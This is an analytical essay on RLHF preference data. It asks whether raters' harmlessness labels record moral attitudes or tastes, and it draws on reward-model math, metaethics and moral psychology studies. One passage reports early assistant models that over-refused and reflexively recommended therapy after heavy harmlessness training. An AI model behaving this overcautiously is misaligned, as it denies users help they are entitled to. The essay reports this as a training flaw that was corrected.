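# Separating harmlessness judgments from helpfulness judgments in preference data: moral attitudes or a second kind of taste?

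## How raters' comparisons train a model, and why harm is asked about separately

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters, mostly paid contractors, read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Some developers ask raters separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The data include only the raters' choices, not their reasons, even though the question about harm seems to ask for an ethical judgment.

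### From a choice to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied an early form of the method to simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. A person watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody had a ready formula for scoring. In some domains, people found it easier to compare two clips than to give one clip a score.

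Reinforcement learning, however, requires a number that measures how well the system has just done. A second model, called the reward model, produces this number. It learns from the comparisons to score every answer, so that the answers raters pick tend to score higher than the ones they reject.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs) and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

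The link between scores and choices is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

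Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A, and so a 27% chance of B. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to make the sum of penalties over all the comparisons as low as it can. The fit is never perfect. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters whose comparisons they were trained on, and about 70% of the choices of other raters.

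The formula does not depend on why raters choose as they do. A prediction that 73% will choose A fits a hundred raters who all waver, but it also fits a group in which 73 are sure of A and 27 are just as sure of B. The score is a hypothetical quantity that would account for the choices, and the mathematics does not require it to measure pleasure, conviction, or anything else in particular.

The raters take no part in the reinforcement learning that follows. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) subtracted a small penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. Their main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons, while the reinforcement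 learning used about 500,000 prompts, most of which another language model had written. The reward model therefore applies what it learned from the raters' choices to many answers that no rater saw. If the raters consistently favored long answers or disliked cruelty, the scores for those answers would reflect both tendencies.

### One pair of answers, two verdicts

A user asks an assistant how to read a partner's private messages. Answer A declines and suggests talking to the partner about the worry. Answer B gives full instructions. A rater asked which answer is more helpful has good reason to pick B, since it does what the user asked. The same rater may well pick B again when asked which is more harmful, in which case A wins on harmlessness.

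*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example with the same structure. When the question is how to become a serial killer, the complete, well-organised answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. The milder case is more useful here because decent people could disagree about it. Some would think that suspecting infidelity excuses looking at the phone.

Suppose ten raters are asked which of two answers, A or B, is better, and six pick A. A reward model that fits this result exactly scores A above B by the natural logarithm of 6/4, about 0.4, which is close to a tie. If the same raters were asked about helpfulness and harm separately, nine might find B more helpful and nine might find B more harmful. The fitted gaps would then be about 2.2 each, in B's favour on helpfulness and in A's on harmlessness. The single question gave a near tie because these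 two large differences mostly cancelled out.

The single label also doesn't show why the six picked A. One may have thought of the partner's privacy, another may have liked the warm tone, and a third may have found B too long. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but also tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the rating interface.

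A developer can tell raters how to settle the conflict instead of leaving it to them. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under these instructions, answer B should tend to win during training and answer A in the final evaluations, even if no rater changed her mind about snooping. Early in the project, they also asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. In the messages example, whether answer B harms anyone depends on whether the user goes through with it, which the rater has no way to find out.

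### Where the two words come from

Helpfulness and harmlessness were originally two of three criteria. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they are simple and memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system. Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later combined honesty with helpfulness when collecting data. They told raters that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer, which left one question about helpfulness and another about harm.

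"Harmless" was a broad word from the start. For Askell and colleagues, it meant that the assistant should avoid being offensive or discriminatory, refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and take care with sensitive advice. They added that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures. Their definition covers both a tactless joke and a recipe for explosives, though a person's objection to the joke might be close to a matter of manners.

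In an appendix to the paper, Askell and colleagues explain why they keep helpfulness and harmlessness apart. They accept that the two criteria reduce to one if being harmed is never in a person's best interest and failing to do what is in a person's best interest always harms that person, since withholding help would then be a form of harm. They still separate the two because in practice they find it easier to tell active harm from merely withholding a benefit. The separation is therefore a practical convenience, and they do not claim that moral judgment belongs to one criterion and mere preference to the other.

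The same appendix distinguishes conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. An honest remark that hurts the user's feelings is a conflict of the first kind, and it disappears once helpfulness and harmlessness are a single criterion. A request for help with a bomb to use on others remains a conflict, because someone other than the user would be harmed. The same is true of the request about the messages, where the user wants access and the partner, who is not in the conversation, wants privacy. A question about how well the answer serves the user gives the rater no occasion to consider the partner's interests, but a question about harm does.

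### What developers hoped to gain

To collect judgments of harm, a developer needs harmful answers, and ordinary requests produce few of them. Developers therefore use red-teaming, which means writing prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to red-team Anthropic's models. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, using their own understanding of "harmful". Showing two answers doubled the chance of getting a harmful one, and the researchers used the resulting pairs to train a model to score the less harmful answer higher.

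Anthropic's helpfulness labels came from different conversations, in which workers asked for ordinary assistance. A pair like A and B would therefore get either a helpfulness or a harmlessness label, depending on which task the worker was doing. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, asked raters both questions about the same pair.

Their stated reason was that a rater who judges one thing at a time need not weigh helpfulness against harm, so the tension between the two cannot bias the feedback. Separate judgments also let the developer set the balance later, during training, by an explicit rule. *Llama 2* (2023) adds that separate questions allow separate guidelines. The Meta researchers also trained two reward models, reasoning that a single one would have to learn both which answers are good and which prompts are adversarial. Each model did better than the other on its own kind of comparison,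 but the safety model's lead on safety comparisons was small, 64.5% correct against 62.8%. This is probably partly because the helpfulness model's training data also included safety comparisons.

Anthropic's results show more plainly that the two questions lead raters to different choices. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right about half the time, so one that does worse must prefer the answers raters marked as harmful more often than not. On a red-team prompt, the answer that complies is usually the harmful one, so the tasks themselves make the two kinds of label conflict. The finding shows that the wording of the question and the choice of prompts matter a great deal, but it is not evidence that the harm labels come from conscience.

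Early on, many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness, where a flat "I can't answer that" already earns a good score. They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They could not have adjusted the mix this way if a single set of "better" labels had combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

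Separate reward models have since become one of the standard responses to the conflict, as the survey of earlier work in *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) shows, but the conflict persists. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents, models that act through software tools, were trained on comparisons for safety, for helpfulness or for both. Gains in either safety or helpfulness went with losses in the other, in a nearly linear relationship (R² = 0.77), even though some of the examples came from models that were both safe and helpful. The experiments covered only four starting models, none near the state of the art.

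### The question behind the second question

Asking about harm separately would have all of these advantages even if the question had nothing to do with morality. A food company that asks tasters about sweetness and saltiness separately also gets cleaner data than one that asks which soup is better, and it can adjust the recipe afterwards. So the usefulness of harm labels doesn't show whether they record moral judgments or only another dimension of what raters like.

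A rater could mark answer B, the instructions for reading the messages, as more harmful for several different reasons, and the dataset would record the same click for each. She may find snooping distasteful, as she does some flavours, without demanding that others agree, in which case her click expresses a liking. If she thinks it wrong for anyone to read a partner's messages, it expresses a moral attitude. She may only have predicted that the partner will suffer, which is a factual belief about harm that someone without scruples could share. If her guidelines mention privacy, she may have applied an instruction. Or she may have had no settled view, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, and clicked because the task required it.

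Specialists in the method consider this unsettled. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions they receive or their own values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks for one, and that the field has hardly examined whether the responses it collects are preferences at all.

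Whether harm labels record tastes or moral attitudes affects what a developer may claim. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. If the labels record tastes, a group with different tastes would have produced a different model, and nobody would have been mistaken. If they record moral attitudes, raters who split over answer B disagree about how people ought to treat one another, and a developer who trains on the majority's choice takes a side in that disagreement.

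## What would make a harm label moral

Two raters may object to answer B, one because she finds it distasteful and the other because she thinks it is wrong to read a partner's messages. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the second rater's state of mind has that the first's lacks. A developer who claims that harm labels record moral judgments needs an answer, because without one nobody could tell what would make the claim true.

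### Disapproval and moral disapproval

The difficulty is sharpest for expressivists, who hold that moral judgments express desire-like attitudes instead of describing facts. A person can express a dislike by saying that she has it or by booing. On the view outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, saying "lying is wrong" is more like booing, because the speaker expresses her disapproval without saying that she has it.

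Björnsson and McPherson's *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* (2014) uses a comparison from Elizabeth Anscombe to explain how beliefs differ from desire-like attitudes. A shopper carries a grocery list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in the cart. When a list doesn't match the cart, the shopper should change what is in the cart, but the detective should correct his list. Desires are like the shopper's list, and beliefs are like the detective's.

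If moral judgments resemble the shopper's list, that would explain why people who make them tend to act on them. It would also explain how people with very different moral theories can still disagree, since their attitudes clash even if they mean different things by "wrong". But a sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly also has a negative attitude, and she need not disagree with someone who thinks the players are morally blameless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* has a similar case, in which Jones disapproves of both lying and Quentin Tarantino's films. A friend who shares neither attitude disagrees morally with him about lying, but presumably not about the films.

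Alexander Miller gave the name "moral attitude problem" to the question of what makes an attitude moral. Björnsson and McPherson pose a broader version, the specification problem, which is to explain what separates genuine moral disagreement from merely apparent disagreement. The same problem arises when two raters give opposite harm labels to answers A and B. They may disagree about how to treat people, or only about what they can stand to read.

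### Insisting that others agree

Charles Stevenson, one of the first expressivists, gave an early answer in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), where he took "this is good" to mean roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". Someone who condemns snooping wants others to condemn it too, but a person can dislike coriander without minding that others enjoy it. Kalderon describes the same contrast from the speaker's side in *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, noting that the reasons behind a moral judgment appear to be reasons for everyone, not only for the person who makes it.

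People also want others to share some of their tastes. A critic who thinks an actor ruined the play will argue with anyone who admired him and give reasons she expects them to accept. Wanting agreement therefore distinguishes morality from tastes such as liking or disliking coriander, but not from every kind of taste.

Simon Blackburn, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), describes a staircase from taste to moral attitudes, with no single dividing line. Simple likes and dislikes are at the bottom. Higher up, a person has a settled hostility to a kind of act and is angry at people who do it, and then wants others to share her anger. Near the top, she is also hostile to anyone who does not share it, and by then she treats the matter as a public concern. On this account, a rater's objection to answer B becomes more moral as it extends from the text to people who snoop, and then to people who see nothing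 wrong with snooping.

Blackburn adds that someone who holds a value identifies with the attitude and resists changing it. An addict's craving can be just as hard to change, so persistence alone doesn't make an attitude a value. Identification is a better test, since many addicts wish they were rid of the craving. But people also approve or disapprove of their own tastes. *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?* (Harold 2008) gives the example of Betty, who thinks the poet Ogilby a better writer than Milton. She then reads Hume's essay on taste, learns that the experts all prefer Milton, and comes to disapprove of her own preference. Her disapproval is about literature, and nobody would call it moral.

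Harold tries to distinguish moral from aesthetic attitudes by how such conflicts should end. His other character, Adam, condemns torture without exception. Adam also disapproves of any moral stance that allows no exceptions even when making one would have better consequences. If he comes to believe that torture sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives, he should give up his blanket condemnation. Betty, by contrast, may go on admiring Ogilby. Harold calls attitudes like Adam's compliant and attitudes like Betty's recalcitrant. He provisionally proposes that moral attitudes are mostly compliant and aesthetic ones mostly recalcitrant.

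This is a rule about how people ought to revise their attitudes, and they don't always follow it. Someone raised to think dancing sinful may disapprove of dancers for years after rejecting the doctrine. Still, a researcher could look for signs of the rule in how raters respond to new principles. A rater whose objection to B is moral should be under pressure to drop it once she accepts a principle that permits reading the messages, say because a child is in danger. Accepting that principle puts no such pressure on a rater who merely finds snooping distasteful.

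### Guilt and resentment

Allan Gibbard held that an act is wrong if and only if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. He later treated judgments of wrongness as plans. On this view, to think that John did wrong is to plan to resent him for it and to plan to feel guilty if one is ever in his position. The plans must be ones a person would make from an engaged but impartial standpoint.

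The formula explains some ordinary distinctions well. Suppose a friend asks you not to read her messages but adds that she wouldn't hold it against you if you did. She has stated a wish, but she doesn't seem to think that reading them would be wrong.

Harold collects three objections to Gibbard's formula. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that Gibbard can't define guilt without already using the idea of a moral attitude, unless he accepts that guilt is sometimes appropriate where nobody did wrong. Shaun Nichols points out that children judge acts to be wrong long before they have the concept of guilt. Blackburn observes that someone might reject guilt on moral grounds, as an emotion that does no good. That person clearly has moral views, but Gibbard's formula wouldn't count them as moral.

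Björnsson and McPherson discuss a society imagined by David Merli (2008). Its members use "wrong" to criticise much the same acts as we do, and they have the same controversies about it, but they connect it with contempt and shame rather than resentment and guilt. Most people would say we could still agree or disagree with them about what is wrong, which means Gibbard's account is too narrow.

Defining the moral attitude by plans to impose any kind of penalty, rather than by guilt and resentment, still seems to leave out some people who make moral judgments. Björnsson and McPherson describe a society that prefers prevention to punishment. Its members plan to stop a would-be wrongdoer if they can. They sometimes threaten a penalty, but very often they think it better to point out what his act would do to others. Their judgment that an act is wrong has no essential link to penalties, yet they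 too seem to have views about right and wrong. Blackburn's wider account, which includes disdain and even dry administrative controls, lets in too much, since a person can disdain an act without thinking it wrong. Merli concludes that any expressivist description of the moral attitude precise enough to exclude taste will also exclude some people who plainly make moral judgments.

Anyone who sorts harm labels into moral and non-moral ones risks defining "moral" too broadly or too narrowly. Counting every objection to an answer as moral would include complaints about its tone, while counting only resentment would exclude the judgment of a calm rater who just wants to prevent the harm.

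### The charge that no account can succeed

In *Some not-much-discussed problems for non-cognitivism in ethics*, Michael Smith (2001) argues that expressivists have offered no plausible candidates for the desires and aversions that normative claims are supposed to express, and he doubts that they can. Part of his case is that moral judgments are like beliefs in many ways. For example, people draw inferences from moral judgments, and it is hard to see how people could infer anything from a desire in the same way.

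Miller challenged expressivism with an old argument that had been used against its opponents. G. E. Moore argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because it makes sense to ask whether a pleasant thing is good. Miller applied the same test to states of mind. Suppose a theory identifies moral disapproval with a plan to resent people. It still seems to make sense to ask, "She plans to resent him, but does she think he did wrong?" If competent speakers find that an open question, the theory has apparently not captured what they mean by a moral judgment.

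In his thesis *Beyond Frege-Geach*, Köhler (2014) describes the two options this leaves expressivists. They can say that the moral attitude is one of a kind, which explains nothing, or that it is made up of familiar desires and emotions, which leaves Miller's question unanswered.

Köhler replies that those who say moral judgments are beliefs face the same choice. They must explain whether the beliefs are about a special kind of moral fact or about some ordinary fact, in which case the open question comes up again. They have a good answer to it. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was also an open question for anyone who knew both terms before chemists settled the matter. In the same way, the moral attitude might be identical with some state that psychologists describe, even if reflecting on the word "wrong" would never reveal it. This answer removes Miller's objection but doesn't identify the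 state. Its main value for harm labels is that it makes the question partly empirical, so evidence about raters could bear on it.

Björnsson and McPherson suggest that, in clear cases, judging an act wrong combines five things. The judge is averse to the act. She accepts the judgment, rather than merely feeling that the act is wrong. She is ready to exchange arguments with people who disagree. She believes or perceives that someone intentionally harmed others, put them at risk, or crossed a boundary that social cooperation depends on. Finally, she is disposed to what they call social hostility, which ranges from withholding small kindnesses to shunning and violence. This hostility typically extends to people who see nothing wrong with the act.

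A harsh verdict on a play can have the first three features, but it is based on how the performance looks and sounds, and it leads to choices about what to see next. Björnsson and McPherson think the features of moral attitudes stay together because the combination protects cooperation. On their account, hostility toward people who threaten cooperation discourages the threats.

Björnsson and McPherson use the same function to explain Merli's cases. People treat someone as a party to a moral dispute if arguing with her might lead the two sides to agree, which is possible even when she lacks one or two of the features. People become less willing to treat her this way as the differences grow. Few would attribute a moral view to Philippa Foot's imagined person who thinks clasping one's hands three times a day is good in itself. Björnsson and McPherson therefore give up the assumption that everyone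 in a moral disagreement shares one type of attitude. They also admit that their psychology is largely armchair conjecture and needs serious testing.

Of the accounts so far, this one is the most useful for harm labels, because it replaces the search for one essential ingredient with a list of signs that come in degrees. But it fits raters awkwardly, because moral judgments of this kind are about someone's act, whereas a rater compares two texts. Any hostility she feels over answer B may be toward the user who wants to snoop or toward the company whose product would help him, and the label does not record whom she blames, if anyone.

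### Moral judgments as beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines cognitivism as the view that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false. On this view, a rater who marks B as more harmful on moral grounds is stating a belief, and if another rater contradicts her, one of them is mistaken. In a subjectivist version, her belief is about her own attitudes. But then if one rater says "I disapprove of B" and another says "I don't", both statements are true and the raters don't actually disagree.

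On hybrid theories, a moral judgment combines a belief with an attitude. In an early version of Michael Ridge's theory, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says that lying is wrong disapproves of whatever has a certain property and believes that lying has it. The property differs from person to person. For a utilitarian it may be failing to maximise happiness, and for a Kantian it may be disrespecting people's autonomy. If the property is causing harm, the rater of answer B disapproves of what causes harm and believes that B will cause it. The rater needs only the belief to answer the question "Which is more harmful?"

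The choice between morality and taste leaves out a third possibility, that "more harmful" expresses a prediction. A toxicologist who ranks two poisons by how many people they would kill makes no moral judgment, and a poisoner could use the same ranking to choose the deadlier one. Similarly, a rater may expect B to lead to a painful break-up and A not to, without having a view about whether anyone should mind.

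The word "harmful" can mix description with evaluation. Philosophers call terms such as "cruel" and "rude" thick because they seem to describe an act and evaluate it at once. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* quotes Bernard Williams's phrase for this, "a union of fact and value". "Harmful" is probably thinner than "cruel". People can say that frost is harmful to tomatoes without blaming the frost. But when they call a website harmful, they usually mean that something ought to be done about it.

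Whether moral judgments are beliefs or attitudes matters less for the labels than one might expect. Björnsson, in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions*, points out that expressivists have made much progress in explaining talk about moral truth, including truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they succeed fully, they will agree with those who think moral judgments are beliefs about most of what a moral judge says and does. "Moral attitude" can therefore refer to the state behind a sincere moral judgment on either theory. The belief that B would make the partner suffer is not a moral attitude on either theory.

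### Two ways to divide preferences

Economists reached a similar distinction without leaving the language of preference, which is also the language of reward models. John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), separated a person's subjective preferences from her ethical ones. Her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, including her concern for herself and those close to her. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she forces herself to be impartial. To find them, she imagines that she must choose a social arrangement while having an equal chance of ending up as anyone in it. If *U*ᵢ(*x*) is how well person *i* fares in situation *x*, and there are *n* people, she ranks situations by the average:

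$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(x)$$

Suppose answer B is worth 3 to the user and −7 to the partner, while answer A is worth −1 to the user and 0 to the partner. A rater who puts herself in the user's place prefers B, by 3 to −1. If she instead assumes she is equally likely to be either person, she prefers A, because it averages −0.5 and B averages −2. The helpfulness question encourages the first comparison. The harm question might prompt the second, but its wording doesn't require the rater to count the user's gain or to give everyone equal weight.

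On Harsanyi's account, ethical preferences also depend on factual judgments, because the rater has to estimate how much the partner would suffer. The account also assumes a moral theory. Someone who thinks that reading the messages violates a right, whatever the average comes to, does not have an ethical preference in Harsanyi's sense, though her view is surely moral.

Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), doubted that two sets of preferences are enough, because people often act out of loyalty to a neighbourhood or a class, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everyone. He also separated sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel sick, and stopping it makes you feel better. Commitment is being ready to act because you think torture is wrong, even though hearing about it doesn't affect your own welfare.

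Choices alone can hide such differences. Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that he would have taken the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one anyway. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of manners, not because he wanted it.

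Sen proposed letting people rank their rankings. Three options can be ordered in six ways without ties, and a person may have views about which of the six she would like to live by. A smoker who wishes he enjoyed smoking less ranks his actual preferences below others he might have had. In Sen's scheme, a moral code is one way of ordering the possible rankings, from most to least moral. There are other ways, and the smoker may be thinking only of his health. The scheme is therefore open to the objection Betty raises against Blackburn, that a preference about preferences need not be moral. The scheme still helps show what a harm label leaves out. We can tell from the label that the rater put A above B in one ranking, but not where that ranking stands among her others or whether she would act on it.

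### Five readings and what they predict

A harm label may record a liking, a moral attitude, a factual belief about harm, the application of an instruction (whether or not the rater agrees with it), or a non-attitude. Dividing preferences into likings and moral attitudes leaves out the last three. Several of the five may be present at once. On Björnsson and McPherson's account, a typical moral judgment rests on a belief about harm, so finding the belief doesn't rule out the moral attitude. The useful question is which of the five would have to change before the rater chose differently.

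| Reading | Stability | Disagreement | Priority over other wants | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Often steady, but sensitive to mood, tone and style | Raters differ and can leave it at that | Gives way when the rater wants something else more | Changes with how the answer reads; may survive the rater's own disapproval |
| Moral attitude | Steady when only style changes | Can outlast agreement on the facts; each side thinks the other wrong | Can override what the rater would otherwise like or find useful | Changes with consent, intention, rights or suffering, and with principles she accepts |
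| Factual belief about harm | Steady until new evidence arrives | Shrinks as raters share evidence | None by itself; she may still want the more harmful answer | Changes with evidence about consequences, not with arguments about what people deserve |
| Application of an instruction | Steady while the guidelines stay the same | Mostly about unclear guidelines or cases they don't cover | Whatever the guidelines lay down | Changes when someone cites or rewrites a rule |
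| Non-attitude | Low when someone repeats the question | Scattered, or dependent on order and layout | No consistent pattern | Moves with almost any cue, and doesn't last |

The entries are tendencies, and the first column is the weakest guide to what is moral, because tastes can be very stable. *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing* distinguishes a passing fit of amusement from a sense of humour, which is a steadier pattern. Someone may fail to laugh at an excellent joke because she detests the man telling it, but the joke is still funny by her own standard. A rater can misapply her own taste in the same way, so an inconsistent label doesn't prove she had no view.

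The column on priority draws on Kalderon, who describes how considerations that would ordinarily count in favour of an act can seem outweighed or even ruled out to someone making a moral judgment. A rater who morally objects to answer B may stop counting its completeness in its favour. This needn't happen every time, since people can have mild moral objections and strong tastes.

As for reasons, Harold cites the philosopher Richard Wollheim's principle that a judgment of beauty has to rest on first-hand experience, but a moral judgment can rest on testimony. Harold thinks the principle is too strong, but it suggests a practical test. One could keep answer B word for word and add to the user's request that the partner has agreed to share the messages. This changes the morally relevant facts without changing the text that the rater might find ugly.

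Psychologists have developed tests for separating moral judgments from tastes, and survey researchers have ways of detecting non-attitudes, but both require more than one answer from each person.

### Why one label cannot decide

A rater could mark B as more harmful under any of the five readings. Suppose, for illustration, that a moral attitude, a factual belief and an instruction would each produce that label 90% of the time, a liking 80% of the time, and a non-attitude 50% of the time. If all five were equally likely beforehand, at 20% each, the label would raise the first three to 22.5% each, leave the liking at 20% and lower the non-attitude to 12.5%. The label therefore makes a non-attitude less likely but hardly changes the probabilities of the other four.

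A thousand more labels of the same sort would practically rule out coin-tossing, but they would do little to separate a moral attitude from a factual belief or an instruction, because all three predict the same choices. A more useful test changes something for which the readings predict different results. Suppose the developer deletes privacy from the guidelines and asks again. If a rater who was applying the old rule would drop her label 90% of the time, a coin-tosser 50% and any other rater 30%, then a dropped label raises the probability of the instruction reading from 22.5% to about 44%, and a label that is kept lowers it to about 4%. These figures are invented, but the argument holds as long as the readings' predictions differ more for the second result than for the first.

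Even varied harm labels may not be enough to show whether a rater is judging morally. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, should change her labels whenever the predicted suffering changes, but so should a forecaster who is indifferent to that suffering. An account that calls the consequentialist's labels non-moral for that reason falls into Merli's trap. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask about something besides harm, such as which answer the assistant ought to give, and see whether the rater would choose a less useful answer to prevent the suffering.

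An opponent could reply that all this is unnecessary because the wording of the question fixes the attitude. The raters were competent English speakers who were asked about harm, not which answer they liked, so their sincere answers were judgments about harm. This objection is partly right. The wording does set the topic, and the results of Bai and colleagues suggest that it affects which answers raters pick. A rater who knowingly picked an answer for its uglier style would have misunderstood the task.

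But a rater can label responses as harmful without holding a moral attitude towards them. Björnsson and McPherson describe a community whose members, purely out of curiosity, attach a certain label to much the same acts that we call wrong, but have never been moved by it. They probably don't think those acts are wrong, even though their labels match ours. A rater who applies a harm guideline she finds silly is in a similar position. If the wording of the question did determine her attitude, it would favour a factual belief over the moral attitude a developer hopes to record. Read literally, "Which is more harmful?" is a question about consequences, and a factual belief is enough to answer it.

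Some expressivists hold that a burnt-out moralist who no longer cares about anything still makes moral judgments, because he means to speak about the same matter as people who do care. The opponent could argue that a bored rater's label might likewise count as moral because of how others use the word. But this argument works only if most people in the community are moved by such judgments, and the label was supposed to be the evidence for whether most raters are.

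## How psychologists tell moral judgments from tastes

Psychologists usually test whether a judgment is moral by asking the person more about it. If she says an act is wrong, they may ask whether it would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it, whether anyone who disagrees must be mistaken, or how much her view rests on her moral beliefs. Each question rules out only some of the five things a harm label may record, so a researcher needs to ask several.

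### Permission from an authority

Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists have used the moral/conventional task since the 1970s to compare moral rules with conventions such as dress codes. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes the task. A child hears about a pupil who pulls someone's hair, or one who talks in class without being called on. The child says whether the act was wrong and how serious it was. The researcher then asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it, whether the rule applies everywhere, and what justifies the rule.

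In early studies, subjects judged acts like hair-pulling to be serious and wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher said, and explained why by citing harm, justice or rights. They thought talking in class was less serious, and acceptable wherever the rules allowed it. Researchers have since found much the same contrast in children as young as three and a half, in adults of many nationalities and in autistic children, but not in psychopaths.

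These results distinguish morality from convention, but not necessarily from taste. A teacher's permission doesn't change whether someone hates coriander or whether arsenic is poisonous. If a rater would still object to answer B, which explains how to read a partner's messages, after the developer had permitted such answers, she was probably not just applying the developer's rules. Her objection could still be a dislike, a factual belief or a moral attitude.

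Kelly and colleagues also doubted that people always judge harmful acts the way the early studies suggested. Nearly all the harms in those studies were ones that happen in a schoolyard, even when the subjects were imprisoned murderers. The researchers therefore surveyed 1,635 unpaid adults online, each of whom read two versions of one scenario and said whether the act was OK. In six of the nine sets of scenarios, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act.

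| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many people changed their verdicts when an act was permitted, although permission did not reduce the victims' pain. Of those who objected to an act when it was prohibited, at least 10% accepted hair-pulling when it was not, and at least 54% accepted the abuse of trainees. But large majorities rejected the last three acts in the table when no authority had prohibited them.

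The change in verdict doesn't prove that people treat the harm itself as a matter of convention. In the prohibited version of the military scenario, a sergeant injures his trainees and also disobeys a direct order, and some people may have condemned him for the disobedience. The order in which people read the two versions also affected their answers in all but three of the scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues could not explain this effect.

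Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza later criticised the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys research that has led many to conclude that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment. But even if the general distinction fails, the permission question can still help identify raters who are only following the guidelines. The answer is not conclusive, because a rater who drops her label when the guidelines change may have held a moral view in which permission matters.

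### Whether someone must be mistaken

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, compared moral statements with statements of taste. They gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements, including that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, that wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong, and that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6 and classified it as true, false or an opinion.

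The researchers then chose five statements about which each student had a fairly strong view and told her that another person disagreed with her about each one. She could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that possibly neither of them was. A statement scored 3 if she had called it true or false and thought the other person was mistaken, 1 if she had called it an opinion and thought that possibly neither was mistaken, and 2 if her answers were mixed. In a second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five seminary students, they replaced the true-or-opinion question with one about whether there could be a correct answer.

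| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

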